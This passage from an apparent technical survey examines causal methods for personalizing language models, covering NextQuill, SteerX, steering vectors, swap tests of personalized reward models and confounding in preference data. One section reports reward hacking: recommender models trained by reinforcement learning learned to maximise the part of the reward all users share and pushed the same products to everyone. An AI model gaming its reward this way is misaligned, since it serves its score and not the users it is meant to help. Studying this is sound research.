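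The random words performed about as well as equal weights, so the choice of words matters. The model that picks them matters too. On books, weights from an untuned Qwen2.5-3B gave 0.1907, not much better than random words. Weights from ContextSFT gave 0.2284, and those from a NextQuill model half the size gave 0.2549, which beats the default. The order was the same on films and CDs. Picking useful words apparently requires a model that has learned how these users' histories relate to their texts. But the true effect of a person's traits on a review does not depend on which model estimates it. The experiment ranks the models by how much their weights help training, and the most helpful model may not give the most accurate estimate of that effect.

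Two of the paper's claims do not match its tables. Zhao and colleagues write that NextQuill's advantage over ContextSFT widens as the model grows. The next table gives the difference in ROUGE-1 between the two methods for three sizes of Qwen2.5; model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| NextQuill's lead | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.020 | 0.066 | 0.024 |
| Films | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.010 |
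| CDs | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.005 |

NextQuill's lead is largest for the middle model size, the one used in the main comparison. The lead widens with size on BLEU, which rewards matching runs of several words. But it shrinks with size on all three datasets when measured by METEOR, which also counts synonyms and gives more weight to covering all of the user's text. Model size matters much more than the training method. ContextSFT with 7 billion parameters scored 0.3879 on books, far above NextQuill with 3 billion.

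Zhao and colleagues also examined whether an item's popularity acts as a confounder. They split the items into less popular and more popular groups, then trained and tested the models on each group separately. They report that NextQuill performs consistently better in both groups. It does so in 27 of 30 comparisons, but ContextSFT has the higher METEOR score on less popular films (0.1745 against 0.1724), popular films (0.1955 against 0.1845) and popular CDs (0.1782 against 0.1639).

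Even if a method won every comparison, the result would provide little evidence about confounding. Popularity is a property of the item, which is already part of $x$, so two users who review the same book review an equally popular book. The possible confounders are variables that differ between reviewers of the same item.

### Steering with past texts

NextQuill changes a model by training it. Developers can also *steer* a model by changing its internal values or output scores while it generates text. *SteerX*, released in October 2025 by a group that overlaps with NextQuill's, uses the idea of a data-side effect to improve two earlier steering methods.

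One of them, by He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, computes an *influence vector*. It runs a model on a prompt $P$ with and without a context $C$, such as "I am a toddler", and adds the difference between the logits to the output $\lambda$ times:

$$\mathrm{logit}(C,P) + \lambda\,\big[\mathrm{logit}(C,P) - \mathrm{logit}(\varnothing,P)\big]$$

With $\lambda=0$ the model answers as usual, with $\lambda=-1$ the context has no influence, and positive values exaggerate its influence. In the bookshop example, $\lambda=1$ would raise the probability of the beekeeping guide from 0.30 to 0.62. When He and colleagues asked 15 people to rate descriptions of films written for fans of various genres, the ratings for personalization rose with $\lambda$ (a rank correlation of 0.67).

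A context conveys more than a trait, as He and colleagues point out. If a user mentions being bad at science, every sentence about science becomes more likely, because the context also establishes the topic. To infer a speaker's attitudes with the method, they therefore compare two opposite contexts, such as low and high proficiency in science, so that the effect of the shared topic cancels out.

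The other method computes a *style vector*. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, take each of a user's past texts $y_i$ and have a general model write a generic text $\hat y_i$ for the same request $x_i$. They feed both to the language model and average the differences between its hidden states $g$ (the internal values at one layer, after the last token):

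$$s_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[g(x_i, y_i) - g(x_i, \hat y_i)\big]$$

Adding a multiple of $s_u$ to the hidden states pushes new text toward the user's style. On six writing tasks, this improved ROUGE-L (based on the longest sequence of words two texts share) by 11% and METEOR by 8% on average, compared with retrieving past texts or fine-tuning for each user. For one user who wrote headlines about child safety, the tokens closest to the style vector included the colon, "ips" (from "Tips") and "for". The steered model produced the headline "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". The user's own headline also had a colon, followed by "Tips for".

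The subtraction removes what the two texts share but leaves every difference between this user and the general model, including some that would separate any human writer from the model. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell users' texts from generic ones by their hidden states, and it did well at every layer, but a classifier that only recognized machine-written prose could do the same. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not separate style from content perfectly and that a single vector mixes vocabulary, sentence structure and organization.

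Later work refines the comparison. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) computes a separate vector for each aspect of style, such as simple or complex wording. It controls content more directly, by using paraphrases that keep the content and reverse only that aspect. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) averages differences within clusters of a user's texts, but still compares the user's text with one the model wrote.

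### How SteerX picks its words

SteerX tries to remove the parts of the history that don't reflect the user before computing either vector. Its causal graph resembles NextQuill's data-side graph, except that the user and the context influence the text only through the match between them. To score a past text $h$, SteerX leaves it out of the history and predicts it from the remaining texts $H^-$:

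$$\Delta_t = \log \frac{p(h^t \mid C, H^-)}{p(h^t \mid C)}$$

where $h^t$ is the $t$-th word of the past text and $C$ is now the task and item. SteerX keeps the words whose score reaches a threshold of 1.0 for reviews or 0.7 for Reddit posts. In other words, the user's other texts must make the word about 2.7 times or twice as probable. A language model then turns these scattered words into a fluent description of the user's style and preferences. For the influence vector, this description replaces the history in the difference between logits. For the style vector, SteerX mixes the hidden-state difference for the description with the one for the original text.

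A threshold on the ratio of two probabilities selects different words than NextQuill's threshold on their difference. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Word | Without history | With history | Difference | Log ratio | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very" | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.10 | NextQuill |
| "luminous" | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.029 | 3.40 | SteerX |
| "Overall" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.10 | both |

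NextQuill can miss a rare word that is very typical of a user, and SteerX ignores a common word that the user likes slightly more than others do. Either score could be described as measuring the effect of the traits, so which words count as "preference-driven" depends on the choice of scale.

The tests used two sizes of the language model Qwen3, with film reviews and Reddit posts by the 100 most active users. The table gives each steering method's score on METEOR, the paper's main measure, before and after adding SteerX.

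| | Reviews, 8B | Reviews, 14B | Reddit, 8B | Reddit, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence vector | 0.2168 | 0.2184 | 0.2086 | 0.2237 |
| With SteerX | 0.2238 | 0.2243 | 0.2089 | 0.2329 |
| Style vector | 0.2099 | 0.2199 | 0.1896 | 0.2148 |
| With SteerX | 0.2140 | 0.2191 | 0.1940 | 0.2154 |

Across all four measures, SteerX improved on the original method in 28 of 32 comparisons. The four losses were small and all involved the style vector. The largest gain was for the influence vector on Reddit posts with the bigger model, where BLEU rose from 2.01 to 3.64. Without SteerX, the influence vector had scored lower there than simply putting past texts in the prompt, which had a BLEU of 2.47. On Reddit posts, the selected words alone helped, and the fluent description helped further.

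All methods in these tests used only the two past texts most similar to the current request, so leaving one out leaves a single text to represent the user. Two reviews that resemble the same request probably resemble each other in topic. If both are about dog films, one will make "dog" more likely in the other, and SteerX may count the word as a sign of the user's preferences. Unlike SteerX, which compares a context with no context, He and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing opposite contexts.

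The paper's example has a related weakness. The description says that the user likes to mention star ratings, and the steered review calls *Marley and Me* a "five-star movie", much as the user did. But the prompt already contained the user's rating of 5.0, which could also explain the phrase.

### From the model to the person

Both methods treat a difference between two runs of a model as the effect of a person's traits. The first problem is that the reference person, $U=0$, has no traits. No such user exists, so overlap fails. At best, a model without a history predicts what an average reviewer of that item would write. The average reviewer of a wartime romance probably likes romances, so a romance fan may seem to have few distinctive traits when she reviews one and many when she reviews a war film. NextQuill's no-history prediction may not match even this average, because $L_p$, like the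 causal loss in counterfactual fine-tuning, rewards poor predictions when the history is missing.

The history is also an imperfect proxy for the user's traits. Anything else in it, such as the site's conventions, will raise a word's score if it helps predict that word.

NextQuill's data-side graph also has no arrow from the user to the item, although people choose what they review. Leaving out the arrow implies that hidden influences on a review are equally common among reviewers with different tastes, which would make comparing those reviewers fair. But because of that choice, looking only at people who reviewed a given item can create a link between their tastes and something unrelated. This happens whenever one holds fixed a variable with two causes, called a *collider*.

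Suppose 10,000 people might review a wartime romance, and half of them are fans of the genre. The publisher gives free copies to a random 10% of the fans and a random 10% of the others. Half of the people with a free copy review the book, whatever their taste, and these reviewers all thank the publisher. Of the people without a free copy, 10% of the fans and 1% of the others buy the book and review it without thanking anyone.

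| | Fans | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of free copies | 250 | 250 |
| Reviews of bought copies | 450 | 45 |
| Share of reviews with thanks | 36% | 85% |

Without information about the reviewer, a model should assign thanks a probability of about 0.5. If the history shows that the reviewer doesn't care for romances, the probability should be 0.85. The difference is far above NextQuill's threshold of 0.05, so NextQuill would classify the words of thanks as driven by the user's taste. But taste has no influence on thanks in this example. If all 10,000 people had reviewed the book, 10% of each group would have thanked the publisher.

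The causal quantity of interest is $P(Y \mid do(U=u), do(X=x))$, which describes what people with traits $u$ would write if assigned item $x$. The paper's formula only conditions on $x$, so it describes the people who end up reviewing the item. The two can differ when traits influence which items people choose.

The estimate for each word takes the earlier words in the text, $y_{<t}$, as given, and Zhao and colleagues treat them as part of the context. But the user's traits and any hidden causes have already shaped those words, so the score leaves out any influence the traits have through them. Conditioning on the earlier words can also link traits and hidden causes, just as conditioning on the item can.

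Zhao and colleagues explain in an appendix that they based their choice of graph on general knowledge of how people write reviews. Other items the user has seen might also influence a review, but they regard these as already covered by the history. They consider unobserved variables beyond the scope of the paper, and say that the method remains valid if there are no unobserved confounders but may need an extension otherwise. They state this condition fairly, but they also take their experimental results as indirect support for the graph, which the results can't provide.

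In the free-copy example, a model that had learned the link between taste and thanks would predict the reviews better, because the link exists among people who review the book. Giving extra weight to the words of thanks would probably raise ROUGE-1, and giving it to random words would help less, since the history predicts them less well. We should therefore expect higher accuracy, and worse results from the random-word control, whether or not the traits cause the words.

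Zhao and colleagues also compared logits with and without the history on 50 training examples from each dataset and found larger differences for NextQuill than for ContextSFT. They conclude that NextQuill learned stronger representations of preferences. But $L_p$ trains the model to produce such differences for the words in these same examples. By default, the model being trained also produces the data-side estimates, so training can raise the estimated effect of a user's traits on a review the user has already written.

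The causal reading is safer when researchers know where a text came from. Zhang and colleagues, whose PerCE method weights words by a similar difference, ran a test on such texts. They gave GPT-4o 100 invented personas, and it wrote a short question and answer for each, so the persona did help to produce the answer. GPT-4o then marked the words in the answer that reflected the persona, and human annotators checked the marks. The difference between another model's predictions with and without the persona identified these words more accurately than asking that model directly. It also did better than searching for words that occur in both the persona and the answer, which found only 26.5% of the marked words.

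The same paper proves that the difference equals a causal effect under unconfoundedness, and argues that this assumption holds because the analysis conditions on the request. That argument is right for the language model's probabilities, which the theorem is about, but it doesn't extend to a person whose history and new text may share unrecorded causes.

### The thanks to NetGalley

NextQuill's paper includes a real example similar to the free copies. In a review of *The Sound of Light*, a user calls the novel a very well written historical romance, recommends it, and adds, "My thanks to the publisher and Netgalley for my advance ebook." Publishers use NetGalley to give reviewers early copies of books. The user ends by saying the review is unbiased. NextQuill's version includes nearly the same thanks and a statement that the review is unbiased, while ContextSFT's version includes neither.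 Zhao and colleagues present the example as evidence that NextQuill captures the user's preferences.

The last two sentences make up 16 of the 39 words in the user's review, and NextQuill's version matches 14 of those 16. This is good prediction, and it raises the ROUGE-1 score. The model most likely learned this stock wording from the user's earlier reviews. But a reviewer includes it because the book came from NetGalley and reviewers who get free copies usually say so. It reveals almost nothing about what the user likes in a novel, or even how the user likes a review to sound.

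If $U$ covers all of a user's characteristics, including membership in NetGalley, the thanks are an effect of $U$, but it would be wrong to call that effect a preference. If $U$ covers only tastes and style, membership is a hidden cause of both the history and the new review, and the method wrongly attributes the effect of membership to the user's traits.

The difference matters when the circumstances change. The prompt includes the book's description, the rating and the title of the review, but not where the copy came from. If the same user bought her next novel in a shop, the model might well generate another thank-you to NetGalley, even though NetGalley didn't supply the book. A personalized reward model trained to prefer texts that resemble the user's own could reward the same mistake. Separating the user's habit from the effect of the free copy would require a record of how she got each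 book, which the review log doesn't contain.

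## Swapping one user's history for another's

Counterfactual fine-tuning, NextQuill and SteerX all compare predictions with and without some or all of a user's history. This comparison can make a common habit look personal. For example, past reviews that thank NetGalley make it more likely that the next review will too, whoever wrote them. A *swap test* replaces the user's history with another user's without changing the prompt or responses. If the scores stay the same, the reward doesn't depend on the user for those inputs, however accurate it is.

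### Three baselines

Let $\Delta(h) = \hat r(x,y;h) - \hat r(x,y';h)$ be the lead of response $y$ over response $y'$ when the model receives history $h$. For a user with history $h_u$, there are three natural comparisons:

$$D_{\text{none}} = \Delta(h_u) - \Delta(\varnothing)$$
$$D_{\text{swap}} = \Delta(h_u) - \Delta(h_v)$$
$$D_{\text{mean}} = \Delta(h_u) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{v=1}^{N}\Delta(h_v)$$

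The first effect uses an empty history as the baseline, the second uses the history of another user $v$, and the third uses the average over all $N$ users. All three are effects on the model, so they need no assumption about confounding.

Suppose $y$ is a lentil stew, $y'$ is chili con carne, and one user in five is a vegetarian. The model scores the stew 2 points above the chili with any vegetarian's history, 1 point below it with any meat eater's, and 2 points below it with no history.

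| Baseline | Vegetarian | Meat eater |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 4 | 1 |
| A meat eater's history | 3 | 0 |
| A vegetarian's history | 0 | −3 |
| Average over users | 2.4 | −0.6 |

In this example, any history raises the stew's lead by at least 1, perhaps because a list of home-cooked meals makes the model favor simple dishes. This is why the meat eater's history in the first row appears to be evidence of a taste for lentils. Swapping in another user's history removes this shared effect, but the result depends on who the other user is. Swapping two vegetarians' histories gives 0, even though the model uses both correctly.

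$D_{\text{mean}}$ is the average result of swapping the user's history for that of a randomly chosen user. It measures how far the user differs from the population, so it depends on who else is in that population. If every user were a vegetarian, it would be 0 for all of them.

### The trouble with an empty history

A model that always received a history in training has not learned to predict without one. Its predictions for an empty history may be poor for that reason alone, which would make the history look more useful than it is.

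*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this error. Its model assigns a news article to one of 15 categories using six articles from the user's history. A small trained component compresses the history into eight vectors, which go into a language model whose weights stay fixed. All rows of the table except the last use the same trained models.

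| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Assembled from other users' articles to match the user's | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, after training without histories | 77.1% |

Removing the histories when testing a model trained with them lowers performance by 4.8 percentage points. But a model trained and tested without histories is only 2.3 points worse than one that has them, so more than half of the apparent benefit comes from testing the model on an unfamiliar kind of input. The reverse mismatch can be worse. When Romanova and colleagues gave histories to a model trained without them, it produced no valid categories.

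In a smaller experiment on movie tags, accuracy was 50.0% with the user's own history, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with none. The user's own history raised accuracy by 4.9 points over no history, but a random user's history raised it almost as much. This experiment had only one training run and no comparison model trained without histories.

*UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for personalized conversations, reports a similar result for a model that judges responses. The judge preferred a response written without the user's profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it had no information about the user, and in 54.8% when it saw the profile. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of this shift, which the paper takes as evidence that the match between user and profile matters, not the mere presence of profile text. The match does seem to matter, but 43% of the shift remained with the scrambled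 profile.

### Choosing the other user

A random user's history usually covers different topics, so a random swap changes the subject as well as the person. In the news experiment, such a swap lowered performance by 10.1 points. Romanova and colleagues then gave the model only the six category labels, without the articles. Swapping a user's own labels for a random user's lowered performance by 8.7 points, or 86% of the original drop. The drop was 3.6 points with a similar user's history, and 0.9 with an assembled history that matched the user's in categories and content.

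Much of the 10.1-point drop also reflects harm from the wrong history. With a random user's history, the model did 7.9 points worse than the one trained without histories. A large drop after a swap therefore doesn't mean that the right history helps much.

The advantage of a user's own history over a similar user's was even smaller for new users. Romanova and colleagues repeated the experiment with half of the users left out of training. The advantage was 3.2 points for users in the training data, but only 0.65 points for the others (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2).

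A match is also too close if the other user has the same tastes, because the swap then removes the effect of taste along with the effect of topic. It makes more sense to match on what users asked about and let their responses differ. *Understanding the Role of User Profile* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) supports this with tests that combined requests from one set of records with responses from another. Responses from the user's own history improved results on most tasks even when paired with the wrong requests, while the user's own past requests added little. Product ratings were an exception, since a rating of "4" means little without the product.

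Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, matched individual records on what was known before the user responded, such as the content and length of the request. They measured how much a history raised the per-token log-probability of the correct output compared with no history. The gain was 0.041 with the user's own records, 0.024 with matched records from other users, and 0.012 with random users' records. More than half of the gain therefore remained with matched records from other users. Liu and colleagues stress that they measured how replacing records affects a language model, not the causal effect of a user's preferences.

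Even a well-matched swap shows only that the predictions depend on the history, not that the dependence is correct. Romanova and colleagues demonstrated this by training the model with each user's history permanently replaced by that of one similar user. Accuracy was 78.9%, almost as high as with the right histories, and giving users their own histories back lowered it to 76.1%. The model may have learned to identify each user by the borrowed history, or it may have learned how the topics in the borrowed history relate to the user's.

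### Describing users by their differences

*Difference-aware personalization* also uses other users as a baseline, giving the model a description of how one user's texts differ from other people's. *Measuring What Makes You Unique* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) develops one such method, DPL, for writing product reviews in a user's style.

DPL retrieves eight of the user's past reviews and finds other people's reviews of the same products. For each product, it sorts the reviews into five clusters and takes the most central reviewer from each of the four clusters that don't contain the user. A language model lists how the user's review differs from theirs in writing style, emotional tone and content. A summary of these differences and of the user's own reviews then goes into the prompt.

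Comparing reviews of the same product removes much of what any reviewer would mention, and it can also remove shared conventions. For example, if most reviewers of a novel got free copies and thanked the publisher, one reviewer's thanks no longer look distinctive. But like NextQuill, DPL learns only from people who chose to review the product.

Most of the improvement came from the history itself. Without a history, the language model's ROUGE-1 scores were 0.228 for films, 0.240 for CDs and 0.271 for books. Adding retrieved reviews to the prompt raised these scores by 0.05 to 0.06, and DPL scored another 0.008 to 0.016 higher. Two other methods also use another person's review, and the better one scored 0.005 to 0.009 below DPL.

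Later versions change how the comparison works. Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, replace the verbal comparison with a subtraction. If $e_u$ is a numerical representation of the user's review and $e_1, \dots, e_m$ represent other people's reviews of the same product, the difference is

$$e_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(e_u - e_j) = e_u - \bar e$$

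where $\bar e$ is the average of the other reviews. The model also receives $e_u$, because the difference alone lacks context. This method did better than DPL. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Inference Scaling for Difference-Aware User Modeling in LLM Personalization*, keep the verbal comparison but let the language model decide which aspects to compare.

### When a swap changes almost nothing

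Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) ran a swap test on several personalized reward models in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. They used XRec, a dataset based on Amazon, Yelp and Google reviews, where the task is to explain why an item suits a user. A language model prompted with a summary of the user wrote 64 candidate explanations for each of 3,000 requests per site. Each reward model picked one candidate, and ROUGE-L measured that candidate's overlap with the user's own explanation.

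Ma, Zhang and Zhao tested six existing methods and their own small ranking model. To supply the existing methods with preferences, they took up to eight of each user's earlier interactions and formed pairs of candidate explanations, treating the one with the higher ROUGE-L score as preferred. PAL, PReF and LoRe fit a set of parameters to these pairs for each user. VPL uses an encoder to infer a user vector from the pairs, and GPO receives labeled examples from the user as context. SynthesizeMe infers a persona and uses a language model to judge the candidates based on it. The small ranking model receives the summary of the user instead of labeled pairs.

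Giving each user another user's parameters or context changed ROUGE-L by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, meaning all of them except SynthesizeMe, which works by prompting. On the Amazon data, the trained methods scored between 0.250 and 0.269, while SynthesizeMe, whose choices were close to random, scored 0.196. The trained methods had clearly learned which explanations tend to match the references, but hardly any of their advantage depended on having the right user's information. The swaps may still have changed many individual choices, since different explanations can overlap equally well with the reference.

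Ma, Zhang and Zhao suggest that the candidates were already personalized. The prompt for all 64 included the summary of the user, so the remaining differences between them may have had little to do with the user. Alternatively, the references may share a common style, so that the same kind of candidate wins for every user. In both cases the labels hardly vary by user, and even a perfect reward model would ignore the user's history. Repeating the swap with candidates written without the summary would help separate these two possibilities. If the swap then mattered, personalization in the prompt would be the more likely explanation.

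A null result can also come from a model that ignores useful information. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) documents this problem, called *posterior collapse*, in VPL. The vector meant to represent the user carries no information about them, and the rest of the model learns to do without it. The paper reverses every choice in a user's history to create a fictitious user with opposite tastes. In a collapsed model, the vectors for the two users are nearly the same. This test is easier to interpret than a swap between real users because the two sets of preferences differ by construction, so the labels can't explain a null result.

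### Personalized RewardBench

Personalized RewardBench bases its labels on each user's criteria. Ma and colleagues took 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that user wanted the answer to address. Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers to each question, a preferred one that followed the list and a rejected one that avoided it. Human raters scored how well the answers met the user's criteria from 1 to 5. The preferred answers averaged between 4.8 and 4.9, and the rejected ones about 1.5. When Gemini-3-Flash judged the answers using the list, it chose the preferred one 98% to 99% of the time.

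That is over 20 points higher than the best model scored without the list, and Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to genuinely personal preferences. But a criterion that is hard to guess can still be one that many people share. In their example, a question about a problem at work, one criterion was communication with the supervisor, which many people would want. Since each question belongs to a single user, the benchmark has no case of two people wanting opposite answers to the same question.

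This also complicates the finding that general reward models did worse when given the raw history but recovered when given criteria inferred from it. The model that inferred the criteria was trained on other users' questions, histories and criteria, and it was given the new question along with the history, so it may have learned what people usually want in answers to such questions. Giving it another user's history would show how much of the recovery depended on the user.

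Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned five kinds of personalized reward model with and without a summary of the user's history. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the summary improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and topic. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, it improved accuracy in only 5 of 15, and PAL's accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points. The highest accuracy for each topic, between 69% and 71%, came from a simple Bradley-Terry model with the smaller base and no summary. Even that model received some other context about the user, so this part of the experiment doesn't compare having a history with having none.

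### The part of the reward that all users share

A reward can depend strongly on the user and still lead to impersonal results when a system optimizes it. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, found this in language models that recommend products. They trained the models by reinforcement learning with a *collaborative reward*, the score that a conventional recommender called SASRec gives a product based on the user's history. To find out what the models learned from it, they split the reward for user $u$ and item $i$ into two parts:

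$$r(u,i) = m(i) + \varepsilon(u,i), \qquad m(i) = E_v[r(v,i)]$$

Here $m(i)$ is the item's average score over many users' histories, and $\varepsilon(u,i)$ is the current user's deviation from that average. This deviation corresponds to $D_{\text{mean}}$, but for one item's score instead of the difference between two items' scores.

The researchers trained separate models on the full reward and on each of its parts. Two controls tested whether reinforcement learning narrows recommendations regardless of the reward. One gave every valid recommendation a random reward. The other used rules that rewarded a model for recommending the item the user chose next and took into account how it ranked its recommendations. The table shows how many different items appeared in first place across all test users (about 16,000 for beauty products and 20,000 for sports products).

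| Reward | Beauty | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,317 | 840 |
| Random | 1,313 | 840 |
| Rule-based | 1,659 | 788 |
| Collaborative | 837 | 169 |
| Shared part $m$ only | 32 | 15 |
| User-dependent part $\varepsilon$ only | 1,830 | 699 |

The random reward changed almost nothing, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the narrowing. The rule-based control is less exact because it used a different learning rate. SASRec's scores did contain personal information. When SASRec ranked the products, it put 3,407 different beauty products and 1,356 different sports products first. But the language models learned to increase the part of the reward that doesn't depend on the user. They could do this by recommending the same high-scoring products to everyone, which is probably easier than learning individual tastes.

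Doubling the weight of the shared part reduced the number of beauty products in first place from 837 to 358, which supports this explanation. However, Li and colleagues note that training on the two parts separately doesn't show how much each contributed to the original narrowing.

A swap test cannot detect this problem. The item's average is the same for both users, so it cancels:

$$r(u,i) - r(v,i) = \varepsilon(u,i) - \varepsilon(v,i)$$

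Swapping histories could show large differences in reward between users even though a model trained on that reward mostly learns the part users share. Developers therefore also need to test whether that model's output changes with the user.

Removing the shared part made recommendations more varied, but its effect on accuracy was mixed. The percentage of users whose next item was among the top ten recommendations fell from 8.4% to 8.1% for beauty products and rose from 4.2% to 4.3% for sports products. For a chatbot, both removing the shared part and using the causal loss would remove the reward for qualities that nearly everyone wants, such as accuracy.

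## Users who write their own prompts

Swap tests on a trained reward model do not detect one kind of confounding that can occur in its preference data. On most chat services, the person who judges the responses also wrote the prompt, so what they want from an answer can influence both the prompt and the judgment. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this confounding by the user's objective, and they knew of no earlier work on preference learning for language models that addressed it. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people do.

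Differences in taste don't cause confounding by themselves. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that 46% of users dislike emoji and 9% prefer shorter responses. If researchers assigned prompts at random, these differences would remain, but people who dislike emoji would get the same mix of prompts as everyone else, so taste would not confound comparisons between kinds of prompts.

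Even if prompts were assigned at random, a single reward wouldn't suit everyone. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives. In their example, a chatbot can tell students about Pell Grants, which help students with low incomes. Most of the students have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to hear about the grants, so the pooled reward favors leaving the information out, even though it would help the low-income students a great deal.

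### Experts and novices

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are experts and half are novices. Experts write technical prompts 80% of the time, and novices 20% of the time. When users choose between a detailed and a brief answer, experts pick the detailed one 80% of the time and novices 30% of the time, whatever the prompt. The table shows how often users picked the detailed answer in a log of 2,000 comparisons.

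| | Technical prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 640 of 800 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Novices | 60 of 200 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| All users | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

The prompt has no effect on any user's preference. If researchers assigned the prompts at random, detailed responses would win 55% of the time on both technical and other prompts. In the pooled data, their win rate is 30 percentage points higher on technical prompts, but only because experts wrote most of those prompts.

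A chatbot that follows the pooled data gives detailed answers to technical prompts and brief answers to the rest. Its users get the answer they prefer 65% of the time. Giving experts detail and novices brevity would raise that to 75%. Following the pooled data would work even worse if a course required novices to ask technical questions, because they would get detailed answers that 70% of them don't want.

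### What each assumption allows

Learning a user's potential verdicts, $L(x;y,y')$, from a log requires the same three assumptions as in the recipe example. Here $C$ is the user's type or objective.

*Consistency*, $L = L(X;Y,Y')$, lets the researcher treat each log entry as one observed potential outcome. The assumption is doubtful if the same texts can get different verdicts for reasons outside the texts. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots on their own prompts, warns that slow responses may make a worse impression regardless of their content.

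*Unconfoundedness*, $L(x;y,y') \perp (X,Y,Y')$, lets the people who judged a given pair of responses represent everyone who didn't. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that this assumption is about who scores the texts, not what they contain. It fails in the pooled log above because the people who judged answers to technical prompts were mostly experts. It holds among experts and among novices separately.

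*Overlap* ensures there are verdicts to learn from. Under all three assumptions, the average recorded verdict on given texts equals the average potential verdict, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts this average into a difference in reward. When $C$ is a confounder, unconfoundedness and overlap must hold separately for each value of $C$.

Because exact texts rarely recur, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require overlap only in their features. They divide the features into those of the prompt alone, $Z^X$, such as its topic, and those that depend on the response, $Z^T$, such as its length or correctness. *Latent sufficiency* is the assumption that these features capture everything about the texts that affects the reward. *Latent overlap* then requires every combination of features to have some chance of occurring for every type of user:

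$$0 < P(Z^X=z^X, Z^T=z^T, Z'^T=z'^T \mid C=c) < 1$$

Here $Z'^T$ describes the other response. These two assumptions make it possible to predict verdicts on texts that nobody has judged from verdicts on other texts with the same features. In the expert example, 200 technical prompts from novices provide the overlap. If novices had never asked a technical question, the log would contain no evidence about which answers to such questions they prefer.

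### Too few conflicts to learn from

In the experiment on truthfulness and instruction-following, a stronger correlation between the two lowered accuracy on cases where they conflicted. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took the responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores for both qualities, and computed the labels themselves. Their reward was one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. Users made no choices in this experiment, so their objectives could not confound the result, which reflects overlap alone.

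The reward model had to work out the weights without seeing the scores. A pair of responses in which one is better on both counts reveals nothing about the weights, because any positive weights give the same winner. Only conflicts are informative, and they become rare as the correlation $\rho$ rises. If the differences in the two scores follow a normal distribution, the share of conflicts is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

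Conflicts make up 50% of examples for $\rho=0$, 30% for $\rho=0.6$ and 14% for $\rho=0.9$. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so ordinary data already have this problem. At a correlation of 0.6, accuracy was 67.8% on new examples like the training data but 59.7% on conflicts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider this a statistical difficulty, not a failure of identification, because unlimited data would contain enough conflicts.

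### Objectives that match the prompts

Their other experiment includes users with different objectives. It uses HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset with two parts. In one part, people mostly asked for assistance and judged which response was more helpful. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses and judged which response was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels so that every pair of responses was compared on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

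This allowed Kobalczyk and van der Schaar to control how often the kind of prompt matched the objective. The two were unrelated at 50% and always matched at 100%, which was the rate in the original dataset. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons. In a mismatched test case, the model might have to predict, for example, which response to a harmful request someone would choose if they cared only about helpfulness.

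The table compares the accuracy of three small reward models on mismatched cases. Each model takes as input a numerical representation of the text from the language model Llama-3-8B. The *base* model also takes the user's objective as an input. The *multihead* model computes features from the text alone and passes them to one of two output networks, or heads, depending on the objective. The *adversarial* model has the same two heads, plus a penalty on features that reveal the objective.

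| Prompts that match the objective in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

With complete alignment, the accuracy of all three models fell below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. As alignment increased from 50% to 100%, the adversarial model's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 68.4% on matched cases but fell by 10 points on mismatched cases.

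A small share of mismatched examples helps a lot. At 90% alignment, about 3,000 of the 30,000 training examples are mismatched, and the adversarial model does 5.4 points better than it does with none. Raising the number to 15,000 adds another 4.8 points. Collecting some unusual comparisons may help more than changing the model's design, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend targeted data collection.

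### The adversarial loss

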